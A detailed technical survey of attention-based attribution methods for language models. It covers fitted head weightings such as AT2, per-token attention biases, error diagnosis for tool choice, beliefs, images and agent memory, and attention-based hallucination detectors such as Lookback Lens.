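Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on news summaries and three sets of questions about supplied texts. They also tested DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a small model distilled from a larger reasoning model. For that model, the sources included its own written reasoning. They used 400 prompts from each dataset and compared the methods by LDS (how well the scores predict the effects of random ablations) and top-5 drop (how much the answer depends on the five highest-scoring sources).

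AT2 consistently beat average attention and gradients, and did about as well as surrogates fitted separately to each prompt using many ablations. Average attention was particularly poor in Phi-3.5-mini, but AT2 still matched the surrogates there. The model's attention weights therefore contained information about which sources mattered that plain averaging had hidden.

In one of the paper's examples, Phi-3.5-mini had to find a kicker's shortest field goal in a report of an American football match. One head in layer 19 attended to "27", "21" and "25", the three distances in the answer, while two other heads attended to apparently unrelated words. AT2 gave high scores to relevant tokens, but the average across heads gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary one.

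Coefficients trained on a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task itself, and coefficients fitted to single tokens also worked for whole sentences. The largest coefficients were in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but were spread more evenly in the other two models, so a rule like "use the middle layers" wouldn't suit all three.

These tests compared parts of a supplied text or of the model's reasoning, whereas many published attention shares compare a document with an instruction or a system prompt. An instruction may affect an answer through different heads, so an analyst would need to include instructions among the ablated sources and test the fit again. The tests also removed sources by masking, as the training did, so they don't show how well AT2 predicts the effect of replacing text.

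In another experiment, the researchers used AT2's scores to remove unimportant passages before the model answered questions that each required two passages. This improved the answers more than pruning by average attention or by surrogates with 32 ablations. The scores are therefore useful, but a method that only recognised relevant passages might also improve the answers without showing what the model had used.

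*MultAttnAttrib* (2026) also supports relying on measured effects. It selects heads for tracing answers to passages and images in long documents. Selecting heads by their causal role in retrieving the evidence consistently worked better than selecting those that attended most strongly to it.

### Cost and missing interactions

Training AT2 takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights. A per-prompt surrogate needs at least 32 passes for similar accuracy, so AT2 uses less compute overall after roughly 2,000 responses. For fewer responses, direct measurement uses less, and researchers are still working to reduce the amount it needs. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (November 2026) studies how many model calls are enough to approximate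 the effect of removing each source. Its guarantee depends on a stability assumption.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that AT2 misses interactions between tokens, so it can't represent redundant sources, such as the contract and the email that both gave the date of a meeting. AT2 also uses attention only from the positions that produce the answer, while its training measures total effects. It could therefore detect an indirect dependence, such as the safety-verdict models' dependence on the image, only if some head at the final token also attended to the relevant part of the image.

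They also point out that attention helps produce probabilities for all possible next words, not just the one the model writes. If "cat" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the model probably attends to evidence for both.

### Image regions in reasoning models

Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, applied the same approach to four models that read images and write out their reasoning. They divided each image into regions of similar content, typically 16 to 128. They averaged each head's attention over the image tokens in each region, then fitted one coefficient per head to the effects of masking random sets of regions. They again used 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, which took about 4.5 hours on one GPU.

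The table gives the range of the four models' averages over five types of task. AttnLRP traces relevance backwards through the network, and TAM uses the model's intermediate activations.

| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.29–0.31 | 0.10–0.15 | 0.01 |
| Average attention | 0.40–0.41 | 0.29–0.35 | 0.02 |
| Gradients | 0.62–0.64 | 0.76–0.84 | 2.5–3.1 |
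| AttnLRP | 0.69–0.71 | 0.84–0.91 | 2.3–2.8 |
| TAM | 0.67–0.69 | 0.95–0.99 | 1.7–2.1 |
| Fitted attention | 0.70–0.72 | 0.98–1.02 | 0.02–0.03 |

Fitting the coefficients made attention perform about as well as much slower methods. Random scores reach an LDS of about 0.3, probably because the original text becomes more likely as more of the image remains, regardless of the scores. Average attention reaches 0.40, only slightly better than random scores.

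The fit depended on the training tasks more than the AT2 results might suggest. In Qwen3-VL-8B, coefficients fitted to one type of task had an average LDS of 0.72 on that type and 0.59 on the others, losing about a third of their advantage over random scores. Fitting them to a mixture of tasks brought the average back to 0.72.

Kang and colleagues also tried larger neural networks in place of the linear formula, but accuracy did not improve. They fitted the coefficients only to examples that the models answered correctly. On wrong answers, the match between predicted and measured effects got worse after about 20% of the reasoning, so the scores may be least reliable when an analyst wants to explain an error.

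### One bias per token

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues fit a number to each token instead of each head. Their method, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO), looks for the smallest change in attention that makes a chosen output more likely. It adds a bias α(i) to every attention score for token i, in all heads and layers, and adjusts the biases to minimise

−log p(target) + λ · Σ σ(α(i)).

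The first term favours biases that make the target more probable. The second term penalises raising attention to many tokens, because σ rises from 0 to 1 as the bias increases, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Each token's score is its final bias. Separate biases for each head and layer made the optimisation less stable without improving the results.

The idea came from prompts with three contradictory statements of a password: "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin". The model favoured "Yin". As the researchers raised attention to the second statement, the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to about 40%, and the model's answer changed.

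The formula doesn't fully match the aim of finding the smallest change. Lowering every bias by the same amount reduces the penalty but leaves all the attention weights unchanged. The formula therefore has no finite minimum, and the biases depend partly on when the optimisation stops. Zhang and colleagues stop after at most 50–200 steps. They report that results vary between runs, which they attribute to the difficulty of the optimisation. They also report that fitting each example separately takes a lot of computation.

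They tested ABO with a needle-in-a-haystack task, in which the model has to find one password in a long, irrelevant text. The hit ratio is the fraction of a method's total score that falls on the system prompt, the sentence with the password and the question. Equal scores for every token show what length alone would give:

| Model | Prompt length (tokens) | Equal scores | AT2 | ABO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
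| LLaMA2-7B | 1,000 | 7.5% | 21.2% | 41.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 4,000 | 1.9% | 6.6% | 18.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 1,000 | 7.2% | 20.4% | 45.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 10,000 | 0.7% | 5.6% | 15.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | 1,000 | 8.2% | 21.8% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | 10,000 | 0.8% | 5.0% | 15.4% |

ABO has the highest hit ratio in every row. The relevant text makes up less of a longer prompt, so the drop in hit ratio with length doesn't by itself show the collapse of existing methods that Zhang and colleagues describe. In Mistral-7B, the relevant text's share of AT2's attribution was 2.8 times its share of the tokens at 1,000 tokens and 7.8 times at 10,000. For ABO, it was 6.3 times and 21 times. Both methods therefore favored the relevant text more, relative to its share of the prompt, as prompts grew, though most of the attribution still went to irrelevant text.

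Scores with a low hit ratio can still predict the effects of random ablations well. Suppose a 16-token message has 10% of the total score, spread evenly, for a hit ratio of 10%, and 10,000 irrelevant tokens split the other 90% evenly. When we mask each token with probability one half, the small irrelevant scores mostly average out, and the message accounts for about 89% of the variation in the predictions. If only the message matters and each of its tokens counts equally, the predictions would have a correlation of 0.94 with the measured effects. AT2 is trained to raise this correlation, not the hit ratio. An analyst who adds up its scores over a long document should therefore check that the total doesn't come mainly from thousands of tiny values.

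A pruning test gives better evidence that ABO also ranks tokens more accurately than AT2. The researchers removed the tokens that each method scored lowest, then had Qwen3-14B answer questions using the rest. With half the tokens removed, accuracy was 81.7% for ABO and 81.2% for AT2. With 95% removed, it was 51.2% for ABO and 36.2% for AT2.

However, ABO measures which parts of the input would make the target more likely if the model attended to them more, and the model may have originally relied on other parts. In the password experiment, extra attention to the second statement produced "Vin", but the model originally answered "Yin". Zhang and colleagues also took 50 maths problems that a model had misread and raised its attention to hand-picked words it had overlooked. This corrected 45 of the answers. They conclude that the errors came from a lapse of attention, but extra emphasis on a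 word could also correct an error with another cause.

### Tracing why a head attends

AT2 and ABO do not explain why a head attends to one token rather than another. In *Progress on Attention*, an informal research note from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues call this the core remaining problem in understanding attention. Their early results also suggest a limit to any single weighting of heads. They trained a substitute for an attention layer that could use a different combination of heads for each feature (a learned direction in the model's vectors). When each feature was restricted to one head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. AT2, by contrast, uses the same combination of heads for every input.

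In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) use features instead of token groups. They write the vectors at the query position and the key token as sums of features. The attention score then becomes a sum over pairs of features, plus terms for biases and for what the features don't capture. They also calculate how much each head contributes when a feature at one token activates a feature at another. This calculation includes the head's output, which AT2 leaves out.

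Their main examples come from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Information from "banana" contributes to both answers, but through different heads. One set attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set when it doesn't. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the query inputs of these heads, attention to "banana" shifted from the first set to the second, and the answer changed to "No". A share averaged over both sets could be the same for the two questions even though the answers are opposite.

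In another example, the model continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The relevant heads attend partly to any name and partly to the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the key side of these heads, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead. They had to change about 3–10% of all heads to get this effect. When they held the attention of the other heads fixed, fewer than half as many were enough, probably because the other heads otherwise compensate.

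The method explains scores before the softmax, so it doesn't fully explain why one token receives more attention than another. The analyst must also compare scores across tokens and look for features that lower them. The features also leave part of the model's vectors unexplained. On a multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues found heads that responded to a "correct answer" feature, but they couldn't fully trace how the model computed that feature. These studies examine a few prompts in detail and include no measure comparable to the LDS over hundreds of examples.

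### What a fitted score explains

A fitted score predicts how the output would change if we removed a source. It doesn't show whether the model copied a fact from the source, used it to reject another answer or passed it on through later text. In the banana example, a fitted score might correctly predict that removing "banana" would change the output for both questions without showing that the model uses different heads for each.

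The coefficients don't identify which heads affected the answer either. Suppose two heads always have the same attention weights, but only one head's output affects the answer. AT2 can't distinguish them, so it could give the larger coefficient to the head that has no effect. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) fits a different kind of coefficient, by removing random sets of heads and predicting the output from which ones remain. These coefficients estimate how much the answer depends on each head, but not which source the head took information from.

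The sum of the heads' contributions may not equal the effect of changing those heads together, because later layers can respond nonlinearly. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) calculates how far each head's output favours one answer over another and adds up these values. It then measures the effect of an intervention separately, by changing all the selected heads in a single run.

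Accurately predicting the effect of removing text also doesn't show whether a model took a fact from the prompt or already knew it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tested whether attribution scores could separate these cases in Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. All the methods scored about 0.5, no better than guessing, including ContextCite, which had the highest LDS on two question-answering datasets. AT2 learns from the same kind of ablation, so a high AT2 score for a document probably can't separate them either.

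## Using shares to analyse errors

Analysts usually start investigating an error from one bad output, such as a call to the wrong tool or an answer that breaks an instruction. Attention shares can suggest where to look for the cause. But a suspicious share may be just as common when the model gets things right, so analysts have to compare it with shares from successful outputs and then test it with an intervention before concluding that it caused the error.

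### A procedure for one failed output

One example comes from *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A user asks Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without any commas. The model begins "In the land of thy golden halls" and then writes a comma. An analyst could investigate this in six steps:

1. Find the first wrong token and an alternative that would have kept the answer on course. Here these are the comma and the word "and".
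2. Compute the shares at the position where the model chose the wrong token. This is the end of "halls", one position before the comma.
3. Compute the same shares for matched successes. These could be requests of similar length that also ban commas, at points where the model could have written a comma but didn't.
4. State a hypothesis that predicts the result of an intervention. For example, if the ban had a smaller share than in the successes, raising it to their level should make "and" more likely than the comma.
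5. Run the intervention, along with a control that boosts another sentence of the same length by the same amount. Repeat both on similar failures, and on successes to see how many they break.
6. Name a cause that is no broader than the result. If the prediction holds for this prompt only, the analyst can say that the low share contributed to this comma, but not that low attention is why models ignore bans.

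The first step rules out most failures. Tan and colleagues had four language models propose the first wrong token and had people check the proposals. They required that substituting an alternative token lead to a correct answer and that the model clearly prefer the wrong token. Only 17% of failures on agent tasks and 41% on maths problems met these conditions. An answer can also go wrong gradually over several steps, and then no single position explains the error.

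The matched successes in the third step have to come from different prompts. If the analyst samples several answers to the same prompt, answers with the same text up to the deciding position have identical attention weights there, so the weights can't explain why one answer continued with a comma and another with "and".

Tan and colleagues traced the model's preference for the wrong token back to the input, giving each input token a positive or negative score instead of an attention share. In the larger Qwen3-4B, the word "commas" in the request counted clearly against writing a comma, but in the 0.6B model it didn't. An attention share can't show this difference because it is never negative. A high share for "commas" could even make a comma more likely. However, their method left many of the maths errors unexplained.

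### Wrong tool choices

*Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, June 2026) uses attention shares to analyse why agents choose the wrong tool. An agent's prompt lists the name and description of each available tool, and Chen treats each of these definitions as a token group. In the main experiment, Chen tested three models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 300 tasks each from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark. The models made 198 wrong choices in 900 trials.

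At the last token before the decision, the correct tool had more attention than any other tool in 80% of the wrong choices, compared with 21% expected by chance. In 90% of the wrong choices, it had more attention than the tool the model chose. Chen concludes that the model attends to the right tool but still picks the wrong one. On this account, the error arises in the "readout", the late stage of processing that turns the available information into a choice.

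The 80% is good evidence that these models had not overlooked the correct tool, but Chen gives no matching figure for successes. If the correct tool came first in 99% of successes, failures would still differ from successes in attention. The 21% also holds only if every tool is equally likely to come first, but longer definitions have an advantage because Chen adds up the attention on all their tokens.

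Many of the 198 failures also depend on how Chen defined a choice. Chen calculated the probability of each candidate tool name, adjusted it for length, and counted the most probable name as the model's choice, without having the model write one. The models were right 78.0% of the time by this measure, but 92.9% of the time when they wrote the call freely, which leaves only about 64 errors in the same 900 trials. So in at least 134 of the 198 failures, the model would have named the right tool in normal use.

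Chen tried several ways to repair the failures and also counted how many of the 702 successes each one broke:

| Intervention | Failures repaired | Successes broken | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the correct tool to the front of the list | 18.2% | 5.1% | 78.0% |
| Duplicate the correct tool | 16.7% | 4.1% | 78.4% |
| Raise the output score of the correct name | 59.1% | 0% | 91.0% |
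| Attention bias towards the whole definition | 90.9% | 2.7% | 95.9% |
| Attention bias towards the description only | 43.9% | 38.7% | 57.4% |
| Steering vector | 90.9% | 1.9% | 96.6% |

(A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the residual stream to push the model towards a chosen output, in this case the correct tool.)

The prompt edits helped even less than the first column suggests. Moving the correct tool to the front fixed 36 choices and broke 36 others. Chen argues that these edits should have helped if the model had failed to detect the tool, and that only interventions at the readout worked.

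However, the interventions differ in how much information they give the model about the correct answer. Being first in a list is barely a hint that a tool is correct, while the attention bias and the steering vector push the model directly towards the correct answer. Raising the output score of the correct name would fix some errors regardless of their cause. A fairer prompt edit would name the tool to use.

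The attention bias was also very strong. Chen added 8 to the attention scores of the correct definition in every layer and head, which multiplies their exponentials by about 3,000. This raises a 5% share to 99%. The definition also includes the tool's name, so heads that copy what they attend to could have written the name directly. When Chen left the name out, the bias repaired 87 failures but broke 272 successes.

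Smaller biases give better evidence. When the models wrote freely, a bias of 8 cut the rate of correct names from 92.9% to 20%. A bias of 1, which would raise a share of 5% only to about 13%, corrected 56% of the wrong names and broke 2% of the right ones. So a moderate increase in attention would have prevented many of the models' normal errors, although this bias was also applied to the name and in every layer. The bias improved only the choice of tool, and the rate of calls with both the right name and the right arguments fell slightly, from 63% to 61%.

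On a separate set of synthetic tasks, Chen also boosted attention to a wrong tool, and the probability of the correct one fell to 2%. Changing attention can therefore move the choice in either direction, but this doesn't show that the original shares caused the wrong choices. In most of the 198 failures, the correct tool already had more attention than the chosen one, so the order of the shares can't explain those failures. An analyst could test whether the size of the shares mattered by raising the correct tool's share only to its usual level in matched successes.

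Chen also notes that the attention bias and the steering vector repaired largely the same failures, and takes this as a sign that both act on the same bottleneck. Of the failures that at least one of them repaired, both repaired 86.5%. But two unrelated interventions that each repair 90.9% of failures would both repair about 83% of such failures by chance. Chen acknowledges that some of the overlap is mechanical, and these figures suggest that most of it is.

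### Predicting wrong tool choices

Chen also tested whether attention predicts errors, using the correct tool's share minus the average share of the other tools. On the synthetic tasks, this margin scored 0.751 over the tokens of the generated call and 0.603 at the last token before the decision, where 0.5 is chance. On the public benchmark, the two scores were 0.893 and 0.787.

The higher scores may partly reflect the error itself. Once a model has named the wrong tool, it has to use that tool's definition to fill in the arguments, so the wrong tool gains attention after the choice. Leaving out the tokens of the written name lowered the score only from 0.893 to 0.876, but that score still included the argument tokens. The scores from before the decision are more relevant for explaining a choice. They also show that attention differs between failures and successes, which is hard to see from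 the 80% figure.

A probe did better than the margin on synthetic tasks with several similar tools. Chen trained it on the last layer's residual stream just before the decision, and it scored 0.97 and 0.98 in two small models. The margin scored 0.92 and 0.57, even when it was calculated with the generated tokens. On the public benchmark, the margin scored 0.90 in one model, where the probe scored 0.74, and 0.82 in another, where the probe scored 0.86. This comparison favours the margin, which was calculated with text written after the choice, while the probe used only what came before it. To calculate the margin, an analyst also has to know which tool is correct.

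Attention can help choose a tool even when nobody knows the right one. Whenever a model's top two candidates had close scores, Chen replaced its choice with whichever of its top three had the most attention. This raised accuracy from 78.0% to 89.9%, so the attention contained useful information that the name scores lacked. But the same models reached 92.9% when they simply wrote the tool's name.

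### Beliefs and false claims

The comparison missing from the tool study is central to *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, August 2026). Nguyen and Salim gave ten language models questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always yes, but models often answer no when X is false. One model answered no to a question about the First Crusade because the user's stated belief named the wrong pope.

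Nguyen and Salim measured each false claim's attention share at the last token of the prompt, averaged over all heads and layers. The average share was higher for wrong answers than for right ones in all ten models, and the difference was significant in nine. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, the average was 7.1% for wrong answers and 3.8% for right ones.

Longer claims tend to have larger shares, so a regression was fitted to predict the share from the claim's number of tokens and whether the answer was wrong. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the share was 2.9 percentage points higher for wrong answers at equal claim length, compared with 3.3 points before correcting for length. The difference stayed significant in the same nine models.

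The claims could differ in more than length. A claim about a famous event may attract more attention and also be easier for the model to recognise as false, prompting a correction. The higher share would then accompany the error without causing it. The regression can't rule this out, because the right and wrong answers concern different claims.

Nguyen and Salim therefore lowered the attention scores from the answer's tokens to the claim. They chose the size of the reduction using 50 questions of each type and tested it on 450 others. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 73.9% to 82.4%. When they asked the model whether the claims were true, its accuracy fell by only about one point, so the intervention had not just made the model say yes more often.

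This is good evidence that attention to the claim contributed to the errors in Llama 3.1 8B. But the intervention changed accuracy by about one point or less in eight of the other models, and lowered it by 2.4 points in Llama 3.2 3B. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had the largest relative difference in attention between right and wrong answers, yet its accuracy went from 64.7% to 64.4%. From the attention figures alone, an analyst would have expected the intervention to work especially well on that model.

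The models that didn't improve may still depend on the claim. Some already answered more than 95% of the questions correctly, so they had little room to improve. The intervention also left attention within the prompt unchanged, so the claim's content could have reached the answer through the words of the question. In the Qwen3.5 models, most layers have no attention weights to lower.

Changing the prompt had a much larger effect. Nguyen and Salim added a reminder that the task was to answer a question about the user's belief, not to check facts. On false claims, this raised average accuracy from 48.3% to 80.7% for "believe" and three similar expressions. Asking the models to check facts lowered it to 37.2%. The errors therefore came largely from a misunderstanding of the task rather than an inability to answer correctly. The attention results fit this explanation but wouldn't have established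 it alone. Nguyen and Salim didn't report whether the reminder also reduced attention to the claim.

### Attention to the right part of an image

Models that read images can also attend to the right place and give the wrong answer. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used questions for which people had marked the part of the image that contains the answer. In several families of models, the deeper layers gave this region more attention than the rest of the image, whether the model's answer was right or wrong. High attention to the region was therefore not a sign that the answer was correct.

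Liu and colleagues conclude that the models perceive the evidence but fail to use it. However, a model could attend to a price tag and still misread the price. The researchers highlighted the most attended regions in the image and ran the models again, which improved accuracy. This shows that those regions were useful. But highlighting may have made the evidence easier to read as well as harder to ignore, so the improvement doesn't show whether the models had failed to read the evidence or failed to use it.

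Direct questions can help separate these possibilities. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) showed a model a photograph of a moth and asked where the species came from. The model wrongly said the East Coast of North America. They then asked whether the picture showed a pale tussock moth, and the model said yes. To count as recognising something, a model also had to reject three wrong names. If it passed, they repeated the original question with the name included. A correct answer to this version suggests that the model knew the fact but couldn't retrieve it from the picture. An attention map would probably have highlighted the moth in either case. Vo and colleagues warn that their labels describe how a model behaves in these tests and don't establish the cause of an error.

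*Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) gives more direct evidence that models can register an object and still answer from expectation. One of its pictures shows a pirate with an eagle on the shoulder, where a model would expect a parrot. In ten of eleven models, removing the colour from such unexpected objects reduced the preference for the correct answer more than removing it from the rest of the image, so the objects did influence the models' preferences. Amplifying 20 heads that write the image's answer into the final position corrected only 12–33% of the cases in which a model had followed its expectation, so weak output from these heads can't explain most of those cases.

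### Editing an agent's memory

Another way to test a diagnosis is to act on it and see whether the model improves. Hong, Qiu and colleagues do this in *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (July 2026) with agents that work on simulated household tasks, science experiments and online shopping. Each agent receives a memory, which is a record of how an earlier attempt solved a similar task. The researchers divide this record into segments, one for each step.

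They select five heads that tend to attend to useful parts of the memory and record how much attention each segment gets from these heads before every action. When an agent fails, a language model finds the first wrong action and the segment that should have guided the agent. A second stage, which also uses a language model, compares this with the attention at that moment and chooses one of three diagnoses:

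| Attention at the wrong action | Diagnosis | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| High on the right segment | Attended but wrong | Correct or clarify the segment |
| Low on the right segment, and not high elsewhere | Missed relevant memory | Make the segment more prominent |
| High on another segment | Distracted | Strengthen the right segment and rewrite the other |

In one case, an agent should have heated a mug in a microwave but opened the microwave instead. It had attended to the right segment, but that segment contained misleading wording about opening the microwave, so the method corrected the wording.

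The researchers keep an edit only if the agent does better when it repeats the task. They edit memories on training tasks and then measure performance on separate test tasks:

| Agent and task | Original memory | First stage edits | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, household | 70.9 | 77.6 | 81.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 67.7 | 68.0 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, shopping | 51.0 | 57.8 | 63.9 |
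| Llama-3.1-8B, household | 26.1 | 37.3 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 76.2 | 80.3 | 83.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, shopping | 41.5 | 54.9 | 63.3 |

The full method helped in all six settings, and the improvement carried over to new tasks. The first stage, which edits the memory without attention data, produced between 3% and 64% of the improvement. The second stage added the rest, but besides supplying attention data, it gives a capable language model another chance to analyse the failure, with instructions to write a note into the memory that states the correct action and warns against the wrong one. Such a note could help even if the diagnosis were wrong, and the researchers would keep it as long as the agent improved.

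Hong and colleagues could isolate the contribution of attention by running the second stage with the attention scores shuffled between segments, but they report no such control. When they removed the 20% of segments with the highest peak attention, performance clearly fell, while removing the lowest 20% had little effect. Attention therefore helps to find segments that matter for a task, but this result doesn't show that a particular segment distracted the agent at a particular step. To test that, they could block attention to the segment at that step and see whether the agent takes the correct action.

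The method was compared with a text-only alternative that extracts reusable procedures from past attempts. It did better for memories diagnosed as "missed" or "distracted", but worse for those diagnosed as "attended but wrong". This last diagnosis is the most similar to the tool errors and the image errors, and here the analyst can use attention only to choose which segment to read more closely.

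### Wrong inferences and how to check them

Several mistakes recur when people explain errors with attention shares. Each has a check that can expose it:

| Inference | Check |
|---|---|
| The right source had the largest share, so the model understood it. | Ask about the source's content directly, and compare its share in matched successes. |
| The right source had a small share, so the model missed it. | Remove it at all layers. If the output changes, the model used it, perhaps through other tokens. |
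| A source has a larger share in wrong answers, so it causes them. | Match the cases for length and content, then lower the share and see whether new answers improve. |
| The wrong source had the most attention while the model wrote its answer, so it drove the choice. | Measure the share again at the position just before the choice. |
| More attention to a source fixed the error, so a lack of attention caused it. | Use a boost no larger than the gap to matched successes, and apply the same boost to a wrong source. |
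| Editing the prompt didn't help, so the prompt isn't the problem. | Try an edit that gives the model as much information as the internal intervention did. |
| Two interventions repair the same failures, so they act on the same cause. | Calculate how much they would overlap by chance. |
| A repair based on attention worked, so the diagnosis was right. | Repeat the whole repair process with shuffled attention scores. |

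## Using shares to monitor a running model

A monitor has to assess an answer while the model is writing it, before anyone knows whether the answer is wrong. If the monitor is used only to choose which answers a person should check, low document shares only have to predict errors, whether or not they cause them.

If an alarm comes with a reason, the reason must also be faithful to what the model computed. A reviewer who reads "the model ignored the document" may shorten the document or move it closer to the question, which is the right response only if the model did ignore it. Researchers have tested how well attention monitors predict errors much more often than they have tested whether the reasons suggested by the monitors' names are correct.

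### The lookback ratio

The best-known attention monitor is *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024). It looks for contextual hallucinations, which are statements in an answer that the supplied text doesn't support. The idea is that a model is more likely to invent something when it attends mainly to its own words instead of the prompt. Each head has a lookback ratio at each generated token:

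lookback ratio = P / (P + R)

P is the head's average attention weight per prompt token, and R is its average per token of the answer so far.

The earlier example has a start token, a 10-token instruction, a 100-token document and five tokens of the answer. If the weights come from a single head, the 111 prompt tokens have a total weight of 0.95, so P is about 0.0086. The five answer tokens have a total of 0.05, so R is 0.01. The lookback ratio is 0.0086 / 0.0186, or 0.46, even though the prompt has 95% of the attention. If the answer later has 50 tokens and a share of 0.30, the prompt's share falls to 0.70 but the lookback ratio rises to 0.51.

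In this original version, a low ratio is the warning sign. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) puts R in the numerator instead, so the same head has a ratio of 0.54 and a high value is the warning sign.

A linear classifier combines the ratios from all heads into one score for a stretch of text. Training it takes roughly 1,000–2,000 annotated examples. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, it learns 1,024 coefficients, which can be positive or negative. A low ratio may therefore be evidence of a problem in one head and evidence against one in another, so the score doesn't measure how much the model looked back overall.

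Chuang and colleagues also used the classifier to steer the model's writing. The model generates eight candidates for the next chunk of text, and the classifier's scores determine which one is kept. According to *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), this reduced hallucinations in summaries by 9.6%. That figure understates how well the classifier recognises hallucinations, because choosing among the candidates can't avoid a hallucination when all eight contain one.

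The classifier also worked on tasks outside its training data, and on another model after the researchers had mapped one model's heads to the other's. But *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* notes that it works best when it uses every head in every layer, which takes a lot of computation for long outputs such as code. The internal sign of a hallucination may also appear at a different token from the one that is wrong.

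### Ratios for passages and for audio

One ratio for the whole prompt can't show which part of it the model attended to. In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) therefore computed a separate ratio for each of up to ten retrieved passages, leaving out the system prompt and the question. They trained a classifier to predict which of Llama-3-8B's answers another language model would judge factually consistent. The questions came from 13 datasets, which they sorted into four groups.

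The passage ratios reached a ROC-AUC of up to 0.77, while ratios for the whole prompt reached 0.82. ROC-AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad answer higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5. The paper's abstract presents the 0.77 as a 77% chance of detecting an inconsistent answer, but the fraction of inconsistent answers a detector catches depends on its threshold. When the researchers applied a classifier to a different group of datasets, its performance dropped by up to 16%.

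To find out why the whole prompt did better, Geissler and colleagues averaged the passage ratios into one. The result still didn't exceed 0.77, so they attribute the difference to attention on the system prompt and the question. They suspect that the whole-prompt classifier had partly learned which kinds of question tend to get wrong answers, such as those about finance.

The evidence for this suspicion is mixed. The whole-prompt ratios had their largest advantage on groups of datasets that the classifier hadn't seen, where knowing about particular kinds of question should help least. Still, the researchers have a good reason to recommend the passage ratios despite their lower scores. An alarm meant to indicate something about the retrieved passages can't rely on a signal that comes from the question, even if that signal predicts errors well.

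*Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) adapted the ratio to models that transcribe and translate speech. Its audio ratio divides the attention on the recording by the combined attention on the recording and the text written so far. It uses totals instead of averages per token and leaves out the written instructions.

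The researchers trained a detector for each of two models on transcripts of 40,000 recordings from the European Parliament. An automatic rule labelled 3–4% of the transcripts as hallucinated. When they compared this rule with human labels, 98% of the transcripts it flagged were hallucinations, but it caught only 44% of all hallucinations. Many hallucinations were therefore probably treated as correct transcripts during training.

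They measured performance with PR-AUC, which summarises what fraction of alarms are correct as the detector catches more of the hallucinations. Guessing would score about 0.03 on the parliamentary test recordings. For Voxtral-3B, the audio ratio scored 0.67 and the model's average uncertainty about each token scored 0.44. For Qwen-2-Audio, the scores were 0.56 and 0.49.

Detectors trained on transcription were almost useless for translation, scoring 0.15 and 0.08 for the two models, where guessing would score 0.05. Detectors trained on translations reached 0.44 for both models. The two tasks shared only about a fifth of their 50 most useful heads for the audio ratio. However, the researchers labelled hallucinations differently in the two tasks, which could explain some of the failure.

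A ratio can miss where in the audio the model is attending. In one of Waldendorf and colleagues' examples, attention in one head of Voxtral-3B normally moves along the recording as the transcript progresses, but during a hallucination it returned to the beginning of the recording instead of shifting to the text. The audio's total share in such a head need not fall, even though the model is attending to the wrong part. They therefore added three measures of how attention is distributed within the audio or text, but in Voxtral-3B this raised the score only from 0.67 to 0.69. *Detecting Contextual Hallucinations in Large Language Models with Frequency-Aware Attention* also criticises coarse summaries, and instead measures rapid changes in attention during generation.

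### What the detectors respond to

A detector can work for a different reason than its name suggests. Binkowski and colleagues propose that several attention-based detectors, including Lookback Lens, partly measure attention sinks. They define a token's sink score in one head as the average attention weight the token receives from later positions. Their own detector, SinkProbe, passes the few highest scores in each head to a linear classifier, without recording which tokens they belong to.

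Across four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets of questions and maths problems, SinkProbe had the highest ROC-AUC in 23 of the 28 combinations. It usually beat the lookback ratios by less than 0.02, so the practical gain is small. But SinkProbe did about as well as a detector built on the distinction between the prompt and the answer, even though it doesn't use that distinction.

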